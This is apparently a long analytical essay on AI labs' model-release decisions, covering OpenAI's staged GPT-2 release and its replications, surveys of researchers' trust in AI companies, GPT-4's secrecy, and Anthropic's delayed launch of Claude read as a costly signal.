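The Middlebury researchers had meanwhile shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases.

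This finding is weaker than it sounds as a test of February's fears. OpenAI had withheld the full model for most of the period, so people could hardly have misused it. And if detectors often miss machine-written text, fake comments could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Still, people had been able to misuse the 774-million version since August and the 355-million version since May. If GPT-2 had been as useful to spammers as OpenAI feared, some of them would probably have talked about their success.

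Cornell's second result had more influence on the final decision. Readers scored the credibility of text from three versions out of 10:

| Version | Credibility score | Gain over the version before |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1,558 million | 6.91 | 0.19 |

OpenAI wrote that the small last gain made it more inclined to publish the full model. This is reasonable, because the 774-million-parameter version was already public and nobody could take it back. But OpenAI had asked in February whether the full model was dangerous, and by November it was asking whether the model was much more dangerous than the one released in August, which is an easier test to pass. A lab that always compares a model with its own last release can publish almost anything if each step is small enough.

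### A student's copy, and why he kept it back

While OpenAI was studying GPT-2, outsiders were trying to rebuild it. Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in the spring of 2019. Through a programme that lent computing power to researchers, Google gave him the use of a large cluster of its AI chips for about a week. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy wrote that the cluster was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used, and that Google had asked for no formal qualifications. He had never worked with these chips or this kind of model. He put in about 200 hours and spent €600 to €800 of his own money.

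Leahy said in a long essay on 6 June that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, and he asked readers to try. He thought the release would help people confront machine-made misinformation. Many who replied supported him.

Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked with Leahy for an hour. He concluded that OpenAI had debated its decision internally much more than its announcement suggested, but he still meant to publish his model. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then persuaded him not to, with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and that by then researchers would need an established custom of respecting one another's safety concerns. If they ridiculed or undercut anyone who delayed a release, labs would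 stop delaying. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would withhold his model, although he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

He had also learned, with OpenAI's help, that his model was poor. In an *Addendum* he published the comparison, in perplexity, where lower is better:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
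| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had built a model of the right size with more than enough hardware, but on LAMBADA it did worse than the record of 99 that GPT-2 had broken. He doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could download. OpenAI had left some training details out of its paper, so he guessed at them. He had also let test data mix with training data, which made his first measurements misleading. He believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but he chose not to continue.

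Leahy's reversal led to a small dispute about his motives, much like the one about OpenAI's. One reader argued that high-status people had flattered him by taking him seriously, and that a grand essay about restraint was a good way out once his model had turned out not to work. Another replied that if status had been his main motive, he would have given in after the call with OpenAI, but he did not. Leahy agreed that his decision was mostly symbolic. He said that learning that the model had failed at first made him more willing to publish, since there was so little left to worry about, but that he held back to show good faith.

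Leahy gave up little by withholding a weak model, just as OpenAI had given up no sales by withholding a research project. But his stated reason is easier to believe than OpenAI's, because he left a clearer record of how he decided than most organisations do. He had publicly announced that he would release the model, said what would change his mind, and then explained which argument had changed it.

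### The copy from Brown University

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a copy of the full model in August, shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million version. They and their colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had experience with language models. They collected their own training text by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. They took the code and most of the settings from Grover instead of guessing at OpenAI's settings. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a similar model, to study fake news.

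Gokaslan and colleagues' model had a perplexity close to GPT-2's on most of the tests they tried. They printed one sample of its writing, which starts by attacking recycling and ends by inviting the reader to join a recycling network. The full GPT-2 also wandered off its subject, so the sample doesn't show that the copy failed. But they measured the quality themselves, and they wrote that they had repeatedly tried and failed to reach GPT-2's developers about evaluation details.

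They gave two reasons for publishing: other copies existed, so withholding theirs would protect nobody, and large language models were the best tools available for recognising text from other large language models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed the search for countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI came to accept part of this argument, writing that it published the full weights in November to help people detect GPT-2's output.

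Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that training cost about $50,000 at cloud rental prices. Howard had reached the same figure in February for a single training run, then doubled it to allow for trial and error. The students' figure also covers a single run, so it doesn't show that he was wrong to double it. They needed less trial and error than he assumed because Grover's developers had already done much of it.

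Neither Leahy nor the students at Brown paid anything like $50,000, because Google lent both the computing power. (Gokaslan and colleagues stressed that Google was not endorsing their views.) The effect of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 therefore depended partly on another company's policy of giving people it hardly screened free use of the scarcest resource they needed. A state propaganda agency would not need free computing power, though a spammer could not count on getting it.

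Leahy finished in about two months, close to what Howard and Lipton had predicted for a copy, but his model did not work properly. The first public copy of comparable quality took six months. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so some others were faster but did not announce it. Replication has kept getting easier since then. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes software by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch at that price.

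### What the copies say about withholding

Gokaslan and colleagues concluded that if two beginners could rebuild GPT-2 for $50,000, OpenAI could not keep it from a well-funded propagandist. They wrote that an "overwhelming number" of interested parties could rebuild it too. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been particularly useful in this case because the work was so easy to replicate.

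But in February OpenAI had claimed only that withholding the model would limit early copying and leave some time for discussion. By that standard the decision roughly worked, since nobody released a comparable model for six months.

The delay came partly from the difficulty of the work and partly from other groups' restraint. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided in May not to release a large one. Grover's developers held back their larger versions, and so did the Israeli company AI21 Labs in the summer. A critic could say that these groups merely followed a fashion OpenAI had started. OpenAI would probably have agreed and counted that as a success, because it wanted other labs to think before they published.

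It is less clear that anyone used the time well. The partners did their studies, and OpenAI helped start a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, an association of AI companies and other groups that included OpenAI. But the detectors were still not good enough in November, and nothing suggests that websites were better prepared for machine-written comments than in February.

The copies are poor evidence about OpenAI's sincerity, because OpenAI had told the public that others could reproduce GPT-2. A critic could still argue that a lab that expects copies within months can't seriously hope to stop misuse, so it must have another aim. That argument has some force, but OpenAI had stated that other aim itself.

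### Whether any outcome could have settled the argument

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. Someone who believed the publicity theory could take this as an admission that the lab had called GPT-2 dangerous, enjoyed the attention, and published the model once the attention faded. Someone who believed OpenAI could reply that a lab with a real plan for staged release would also publish the full model if the earlier stages had done no visible harm. To choose between these accounts, we need to ask what else could have happened and which account would have predicted it.

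| Possible outcome | If OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of concern | If OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for attention |
|---|---|---|
| No misuse appears, and OpenAI publishes the full model in stages (this happened) | Likely | Likely, since every stage makes news |
| OpenAI publishes the full model after a few weeks without studying it | Very unlikely | Quite likely |
| Serious misuse appears, and OpenAI publishes the next size on schedule | Very unlikely | Possible |
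| Serious misuse appears, and OpenAI stops | Likely | Possible, since it would prove the lab right |
| No misuse appears, and OpenAI never publishes | Possible | Possible |

The full release fits both accounts about equally well, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Two of the other possible outcomes would have badly damaged the case for OpenAI's sincerity. Neither occurred, but this is only weak evidence that the lab was sincere, because a lab that wanted attention could easily have avoided them too.

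None of the outcomes would have refuted the publicity theory. It would have been weakened only if OpenAI had put a lot of effort into something that brought no attention, and there is little evidence that it did. OpenAI's staff spent months on partnerships, detectors and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models, which is more tedious work than one would expect for a publicity stunt. They also spent an hour talking privately with Leahy, a student who was about to undermine their decision, and did not accuse him of anything. But OpenAI announced most of the work in blog posts, and it had an obvious interest in talking Leahy out of his plan.

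OpenAI could have made its account easier to test. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might still change its plan to release the full model, but it did not say which findings would. The later results were mixed. OpenAI published the model even though the Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 and the detector fell well short of the accuracy OpenAI had called necessary. Because OpenAI had set no threshold, it could describe almost any results as good enough. If it had said beforehand that it would wait for a detector with 99.9% accuracy, everyone could have seen whether it kept its word.

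OpenAI had a decent reason to publish despite those results, since the copy from Brown was already available and waiting would have protected very few people. But this raises the question of whom the last three months of the staged release had protected. In November OpenAI wrote that others had released larger models since August, and that it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process".

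OpenAI called the decision an experiment and a case study from the beginning, so it did not invent this reason afterwards. Clark told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that if none exist, someone has to create them. His remark suggests that OpenAI might have withheld GPT-2 even if it had thought the danger was small. The remark also fits the charge of self-importance, because a lab that sets an example for its field must think the field will follow.

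### How people can disagree in good faith

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, offer an explanation of the dispute that does not assume anyone is lying. They mention GPT-2 only to illustrate how heated the subject can become, and cite Lipton as a critic who thought OpenAI's decision was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. They acknowledge that some people value openness so highly that they would oppose almost any restriction, but suspect that most of the disagreement comes from three kinds of belief.

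Beliefs about risk concern the harms of both publishing and withholding. People may misuse published research, but secrecy can leave control over AI with a few rich labs and countries. Beliefs about efficacy concern whether restricting a release works. A restriction may achieve nothing if someone else will soon build and publish the same thing, but a delay can still help if defenders use the time, as they often do in computer security. Beliefs about future needs matter because a person who expects far more dangerous systems soon has a reason to practise caution now, even on a model that doesn't need it.

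The people in the GPT-2 dispute fit this scheme well. Delip Rao had thought the risk was small. Huyen doubted that the delay worked but thought it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the attempt to design a gradual release but questioned whether it needed "all the fanfare". He was not opposed to caution, since his own institute had released Grover in stages.

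Leahy is the clearest case. He moved from publishing to withholding in a week because Shlegeris persuaded him about future needs, while most of his views about the danger of GPT-2 and the value of withholding it stayed the same. Two honest people who disagree about future needs can therefore easily reach opposite decisions.

Whittlestone and Ovadya show that the quarrel can be explained without bad faith, but they don't show that there was none. They were aware of the possibility, and wanted established procedures for deciding what to publish partly so that labs "cannot use misuse as an excuse" for keeping their advances to themselves. They pointed to biology, where specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk, so that laboratories don't judge their own work alone. They also noted that AI researchers were less open than they liked to believe. Few researchers published complete,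 working systems, and they chose which results to promote and to whom, often for practical or commercial reasons.

Google had said publicly in 2019 that it reviewed its research for possible abuse before sharing it, weighing the benefits against the risks case by case. Like OpenAI, it made these decisions itself. Whittlestone and Ovadya asked who else should take part, who should manage the process and who should fund it, and left the answers to later work.

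## What surveys show about researchers' trust in AI companies

Most of the evidence about how researchers reacted to GPT-2 comes from people who chose to write about it, but surveys can also reach those who did not. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report a survey they ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, when OpenAI had published the half-size version of GPT-2 but not yet the full model.

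The survey went by email to 3,030 researchers who had presented work at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, in 2015 or 2018. At least part of it was answered by 524 of them (17%). Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had fewer citations. The sample leans towards theory and probably misses many people who build products at companies and rarely publish.

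Zhang and colleagues thank more than a dozen people for feedback, including Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in OpenAI's GPT-2 decision. This connection is small but relevant to interpreting OpenAI's score.

### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

For the trust question, people supposed that an organisation could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI, then rated how much they trusted it to do so "in the best interests of the public". The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) through 1 (not too much) and 2 (a fair amount) to 3 (a great deal). People were meant to take the organisation's ability for granted and judge only its benevolence and integrity.

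| Level of trust | Organisations, with average scores |
|---|---|
| High | Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN (both above 2), the European Union (1.98), the Partnership on AI (1.89), the United Nations (1.74) |
| Moderate | Most Western technology companies, with OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft ahead of Apple and Amazon |
| Low | Facebook, the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, the US and Chinese governments, and national militaries (0.73 for the US military among researchers in the US) |

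"High" and "moderate" are relative here. No company, not even OpenAI, averaged more than 2, which corresponds to a fair amount of trust. Researchers differed most from the American public in their trust of the military, which the public rated 1.56 in a 2018 survey.

Each person rated only five organisations, picked at random from a list of about twenty, so probably only 100 to 150 people rated OpenAI, which makes the averages rather imprecise. The gap of 0.24 between the European Union and the United Nations was statistically significant (p = 0.010), so a gap of less than about 0.18 could easily be due to chance. This applies to the small differences among OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, but Facebook scored so far below them that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

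OpenAI was thus among the most trusted companies seven months after prominent researchers had accused it of fear-mongering. If most of the field had privately agreed with them, we would expect a score closer to Facebook's, so the survey is some evidence that the angriest posts about GPT-2 were not typical. We can't tell from it whether the affair reduced trust in OpenAI, because nobody had asked these researchers the same question before February 2019. Their trust might also have been affected by OpenAI's announcement in March 2019 that it would become a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid of a business and a non-profit.

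Facebook scored low even though it gave away a lot of its AI software, including PyTorch, which many researchers used every day. Openness evidently wasn't enough to make researchers trust a company with advanced AI.

### What they thought researchers should share

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Each respondent rated three of the seven on a scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". The second-highest rating meant that researchers need a very strong reason not to share, and the third-highest meant only that they are encouraged to share.

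About 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents thought that researchers should almost always share their results and a detailed description of their methods. They wanted to encourage researchers to share code, training data and trained models, but not to require it. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers.

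By this standard, OpenAI broke no firm rule by withholding GPT-2's weights, since only 22% of respondents thought there was such a rule. The other 78% would not necessarily have approved, though. Anyone who chose the second-highest level could still have thought OpenAI's reason was too weak, as many researchers complained in February. OpenAI may have come closer to breaking the field's norms by leaving some training details out of its paper, which Connor Leahy later had to guess at, but this omission drew much less anger.

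A majority also supported review before publication, which Zhang and colleagues defined as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, well-informed discussions about the ethical implications of publishing work that might do harm. When asked whether research institutions, including companies, should adopt it, 20% of respondents strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed.

The 59% is a majority of those who replied, but 83% of the people invited did not reply. If only 40% of those were in favour, support among everyone invited would be about 43%. Zhang and colleagues compared the careers and backgrounds of people who replied and people who did not, and found no worrying bias, but they could not compare their opinions.

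Someone could support such a review and still think OpenAI reached the wrong conclusion, because the question was about holding a discussion, not withholding anything. It also didn't specify who should do the review. OpenAI and Google had both reviewed their own work. A year after the survey, NeurIPS tried using outside reviewers. It required an impact statement with every paper and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers reviewed them.

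### Why familiarity with AI safety matters

Respondents' familiarity with AI safety and the priority they thought it should have both predicted their support for review. Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Respondents rated their familiarity from 0 (never heard of it) to 4 (had worked on it). They rated the priority it should have from "much less" to "much more" than at present, and 68% wanted it to have more.

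Multiple regression, the statistical method used, estimates how much support rises with one characteristic among people who are similar in the other characteristics the researchers included. It doesn't show why support rises. People may become more cautious about publishing as they learn about the risks, or people who are already cautious may take up AI safety. Colleagues could also influence both, since someone who works in a group that worries about misuse will hear about safety research and publication policy from them.

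All of these explanations are weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI's caution could only have been an act. Researchers who knew about AI safety, including those with nothing to sell, tended to favour this kind of caution, and OpenAI employed many people who worked on the subject. These researchers could all have been mistaken, and people who specialise in a risk have reason to think it important, but OpenAI could have shared their mistake and still been sincere.

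The finding also fits Whittlestone and Ovadya's suggestion that disputes about openness come largely from different beliefs about risk. If so, whether people criticize or defend a lab probably depends partly on what they thought about safety before they looked at anything the lab did.

### Trusting a lab and believing its reasons

A trust score reflects a researcher's general judgement of an organisation, which can easily differ from their view of whether it acted in bad faith on a particular decision. A researcher might give OpenAI a 2 because its staff seem well-meaning, and still think that somebody there used GPT-2 to get publicity. Another might give Facebook a 0 but still believe it was withholding a model for safety, because the decision plainly cost it money.

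The question's wording also means that a low score doesn't show whether a respondent doubted OpenAI's sincerity. An organisation can fail to serve the public because it is selfish or because it is sincerely mistaken about what the public needs. Someone who thought that OpenAI was honest but carried away by the idea of a singularity could well have given it the same low score as someone who thought the whole thing was marketing.

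Respondents who took their first degree in China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than those who took theirs in the US did. This difference probably has more to do with people's general attitude to companies than with any particular lab's record.

### Later surveys

The largest survey since then took place in the summer of 2024. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people (4.3% of those invited), 77% of whom worked at universities or research organisations.

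A majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and most agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source. The second result does not by itself show that researchers have become keener on openness since 2019. The 22% reported that year counts only people who said that researchers must share a trained model every time, while the 2024 figure counts anyone who agreed with a general statement. O'Donovan and colleagues also did not define "open-source", so some people may have had only the weights in mind and others the training data and code as well.

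A researcher can think that companies have too much influence over what the field studies and still believe a company that says its model is dangerous, so researchers' complaint about industry's role is not quite distrust either.

O'Donovan and colleagues came closer to asking about motives when they had people write down their biggest worry about AI. They sorted the 3,718 answers into categories, placing each answer in up to three.

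| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development driven by profit | 3.2% |
| Technology companies' control and behaviour | 2.1% |

These figures don't show how many researchers distrust companies, because someone who distrusts them but worries even more about misinformation may have mentioned only misinformation. The hype category also covers more than exaggeration by labs. In the answer that O'Donovan and colleagues quote as typical of it, the respondent complains about ordinary people who overhype AI or think it evil.

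Among people who didn't think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things a person can) was inevitable, 10% named hype as a worry, compared with 2% of those who did. This difference is consistent with people judging warnings by what they already believe. A researcher who doubts that AGI is coming will more readily think that an alarming announcement is exaggerated, and may then look for the lab's reason for exaggerating.

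Company researchers named hype more often than university researchers did (7% versus 4%), so resentment among academics who can't afford to train large models can't fully explain the dislike of exaggerated claims. Company researchers may see more of the exaggeration, or it may make their own work harder.

Other recent surveys measure attitudes related to trust rather than trust itself. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 people who research or develop AI, recruited mainly through email lists, social media and industry contacts. Of these, 64% opposed letting companies train models on copyrighted material without explicit consent, and 31% were in favour. Loakman and Lin suggest, as one possible explanation, that some of those in favour may have a conflict of interest, since free data could help their careers. This explanation has the same weakness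 as the charge that OpenAI had something to gain.

*LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) asked researchers who might use language models in their work whether it mattered if the maker was a commercial company or an open-source or non-profit one. Some said it made no difference. Others trusted open models more, mostly because outsiders can check them or because the researchers' own data would be safer, and one worried that commercial interests would affect the results. Much of this trust comes from being able to inspect the product and doesn't require any view of the maker's intentions.

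In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts in the US about governance and responsibility. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, both the experts and the public wanted more regulation, which suggests that the experts didn't want to leave safety entirely to the companies' judgement. But people can want regulation even if they believe the companies are sincere.

None of these results can be compared with the 2019 trust scores to show a trend, and all the answers predate the 2026 disputes over withheld models.

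### What a survey of motives would have to ask

A useful survey would ask about a particular decision to withhold a model. It would ask separately how dangerous the model was, whether the lab believed it was dangerous, whether the lab was sincere about its reasons, and what effect withholding the model had. It would also let respondents say how much each possible motive mattered, instead of making them choose one.

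*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked the public whether they trust the makers of large language models to put "safety over profits". It averaged the answers with those to two other questions, one of them about whether an AI's creators can control it. The "safety over profits" question would be a good start for a survey about labs' motives, but that survey would have to report the answers separately, since a lab can have good intentions and little control.

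The survey could include an experiment in which half the researchers read a description of a withheld model that names the lab, and the other half read the same description without the name. If those who see the name are much more suspicious, they are judging the lab's reputation as well as its decision. A second version could vary whether the lab had spare computing power and whether it gave up sales, to test whether researchers treat a sacrifice as evidence that the lab's stated reason is sincere.

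Such an experiment would need about 385 people in each group, or 770 in all, if 50% of one group and 40% of the other would call the decision sincere. That sample would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Getting that many responses would take about 4,500 invitations at the response rate Zhang and colleagues achieved, but about 18,000 if only 4.3% gave usable answers, as in the 2024 survey.

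To find out whether a release changes researchers' minds, surveyors would have to question the same people regularly, perhaps every six months, so that their earlier answers were on record when a lab next withheld a model. They should also ask whether the researchers had posted about the decision. Comparing those who had with those who hadn't would show how far the public quarrel differs from what the rest of the field thinks.

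## GPT-4's secrecy and Claude's delay: mixed motives and costly signals, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI offered its next language model, GPT-3, as a product. In June 2020 it began giving access through an API, at first only to applicants it had approved. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, against GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues write in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that people could give GPT-3 a new task just by describing the task in a prompt, an ability its developers had neither trained it for nor expected.

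OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The first was commercial, that sales would help pay for its research. The second was that few organisations could afford to run such a large model, so an API would make it available to smaller businesses, which were also potential customers. The third was about safety, that OpenAI could restrict access for customers who misused the model.

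All of this may have been true, but OpenAI's motives were harder to read than they had been in 2019. OpenAI had not been selling GPT-2, but its GPT-3 business depended on keeping the weights private. A company unconcerned about misuse would have kept them private too, so the decision is almost no evidence that OpenAI was concerned.

### The details missing from the GPT-4 report

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and immediately sold it to ChatGPT subscribers and businesses. This time it withheld information about how it had made the model. Its 98-page technical report left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing power used in training, the training method and how OpenAI had built the dataset. In the report, OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

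In an interview with Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said of GPT-4's secrecy that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models became capable of great harm. He also told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that competition was the main reason and that safety would require secrecy in future.

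Sutskever's ranking is easier to believe than a claim that OpenAI acted purely out of concern for safety would have been, because it did nothing to make the company look responsible. It doesn't quite settle whether OpenAI would have kept the details secret for safety alone, because the less important of two reasons can still be enough by itself. But Sutskever mostly described the danger as a future one, so it is hard to argue that fear of misuse alone would have led OpenAI to hide GPT-4's size in 2023.

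The secrecy is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive, since hiding a training method slows down a commercial rival and a reckless developer equally. Even the carbon footprint, which Kahn lists among the details OpenAI withheld, might help a competitor estimate how much computing power the company had used. OpenAI could have helped outsiders distinguish a safety motive from a commercial one by sharing the details in confidence with safety researchers who did not compete with it. Sutskever said some academic institutions had access to its systems, but using a model is different from knowing how OpenAI built it.

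Vincent also asked about legal risk, a motive the technical report did not mention. Companies that made image generators were being sued over copyrighted training material, and some people suspected OpenAI of hiding its data to avoid similar lawsuits. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. His silence is weak evidence, because a company's lawyers would probably advise against answering such a question whatever the truth was.

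Speaking to Vincent about OpenAI's earlier openness, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." The change was less sudden than this suggests, since he had already called sharing everything a short-term strategy in OpenAI's early days. In the same interview he predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed in 2024 did not find it obvious.

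### How researchers responded

Vincent reports that most of the first reactions to the secrecy were negative. The critics he quotes argued about its consequences and did not accuse OpenAI of faking its concern. They had less reason to make that accusation than critics did in 2019, since OpenAI had volunteered its commercial motive.

Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a company that makes tools for exploring data, joked that people could now "call it shut on 'Open' AI". He argued that nobody could tell where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what it was trained on, and compared it to a self-driving car never trained in snow. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, accepted that a company had every right to keep such secrets. But he thought OpenAI had set a bad precedent, because outside researchers could not suggest proper fixes for a model they knew so little about.

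Sutskever conceded part of this, saying that more could be learned about the models if more people could study them. But he thought the risks of openness outweighed this benefit, or soon would.

Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons to withhold the details, but she worried about power over AI becoming concentrated in a few companies. When she wrote about openness with Aviv Ovadya in 2019, they had not settled who should make such decisions. By 2023 she thought companies should not make them alone, and independent third parties should help judge a model's risks and whether to release it.

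OpenAI also had to reconcile its safety argument with releasing GPT-4 at all. Sutskever told Kahn that the model was flawed, but that OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough and was monitoring for violations of its terms of use. Ryan Lowe, who had defended OpenAI's good faith over GPT-2 while a doctoral student, now co-led its work on making models do what people want. He said the company had spent about six months after the main training making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. That work is some evidence of care, but it also improved the product, so a company interested only in sales might have done some of it too.

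### Anthropic's account of the first Claude

Six days before GPT-4 came out, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay about its purpose. Anthropic wrote that AI might affect the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, perhaps starting in the coming decade. It admitted that this might sound grandiose, and that almost everyone who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong. So observers who say Anthropic believes transformative AI is imminent are repeating the company's own account.

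In the essay, Anthropic also described delaying the release of Claude, its main model. It had trained the first version in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Anthropic did not want to speed up AI progress by demonstrating what the newest systems could do. It wrote that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

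OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 because it worried about what people would do with the model, while Anthropic delayed Claude because it worried about how other labs would react to seeing it. Anthropic's delay could therefore work only while no competitor offered something similar, and it had much less to gain by waiting once ChatGPT was public.

In his notes on the essay, *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak found it unpersuasive. He objected that it never discussed the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face enormous pressure to go faster. If Anthropic meant to resist that pressure, he wanted a long explanation of how. He also wanted to know how its behaviour would affect other labs. His criticism is mostly about Anthropic's future behaviour, but it also applies to the 2022 delay, because readers can't judge what Anthropic gave up without knowing what it stood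 to gain.

### How *Decoding Intentions* read the delay

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner on how policymakers can judge what governments and companies really intend to do with AI. Toner was a director at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board. Most of the report concerns governments, but one of its three case studies is about companies that develop large language models.

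The report sorts costly signals into four kinds, according to when the sender pays.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future | Continued accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
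| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of earning the money back | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Claude's delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue. They argued that waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, because it showed that the company was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had apparently caused elsewhere.

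Imbrie, Daniels and Toner were less impressed by OpenAI's signals. With GPT-4, OpenAI had published a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and what its developer has done about them. Researchers who wanted to understand those risks received it well, but the three thought it had done little to convince people more broadly of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had hurried to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Their report also mentions criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of its data labellers, and how easily users got around its safeguards.

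This comparison is slightly uneven because the report judges Anthropic mainly by what it intended and gave up, but OpenAI largely by how its rivals reacted. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview", and its customers were already widely using the model behind it. Kahn writes that the chatbot surprised almost everyone. If OpenAI did not foresee its rivals' rush to respond, that rush is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions. The report partly allows for this by presenting the episode as an example of a deliberate signal overshadowed by actions that were not meant to reveal intent.

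A harder problem is that the report assumes part of what the signal is supposed to show. It states that Anthropic aimed to promote good industry norms, not to recoup its losses later by winning more of the market. If Anthropic instead expected its reputation for restraint to attract customers, staff or investors, the delay was a reducible cost, and an ambitious company with little interest in safety might have delayed too.

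### What the delay cost

By waiting, Anthropic lost early sales, the chance to introduce the public to chatbots, and a source of training data. Lowe told Kahn that OpenAI had used feedback from ChatGPT's users to improve GPT-4, and Kahn pointed out that this could give OpenAI a lead its rivals would struggle to close.

These losses look enormous now, but Anthropic's leaders could not have known in the spring of 2022 how large they would be. A signal's credibility depends on the cost the sender expected. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab thought an early release had a 5% chance of bringing in $1 billion and a 95% chance of bringing in $10 million. It would expect to lose about $60 million by waiting. If it valued a reputation for restraint at $100 million, it would wait even if it cared nothing about safety. An observer looking back after chatbots had succeeded might see a sacrifice of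 $1 billion and wrongly conclude that only a sincere lab would have made it.

Anthropic may also have been unable to collect much of the money. It was about a year old when it trained Claude, had never launched a product, and would have needed chips, engineers and safeguards to serve many people.

The delay still has some value as evidence. Even a small chance of being first in an important market is worth something, and most start-ups would have been keen to show investors and the public a working chatbot. Anthropic's delay was probably a stronger signal than OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, but how much stronger depends on figures that only Anthropic had.

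### Who could check it, and whether Claude was ready

A delay works as a signal only if people know about it. Anthropic publicly explained its delay in March 2023, when it was about to release Claude anyway. Outsiders then had to take its word for when it had trained the model, how good the model had been and why it had waited. Rosenstock asks how hard any signal of good intentions is to fake, and a lab can easily say afterwards that it could have released a model earlier.

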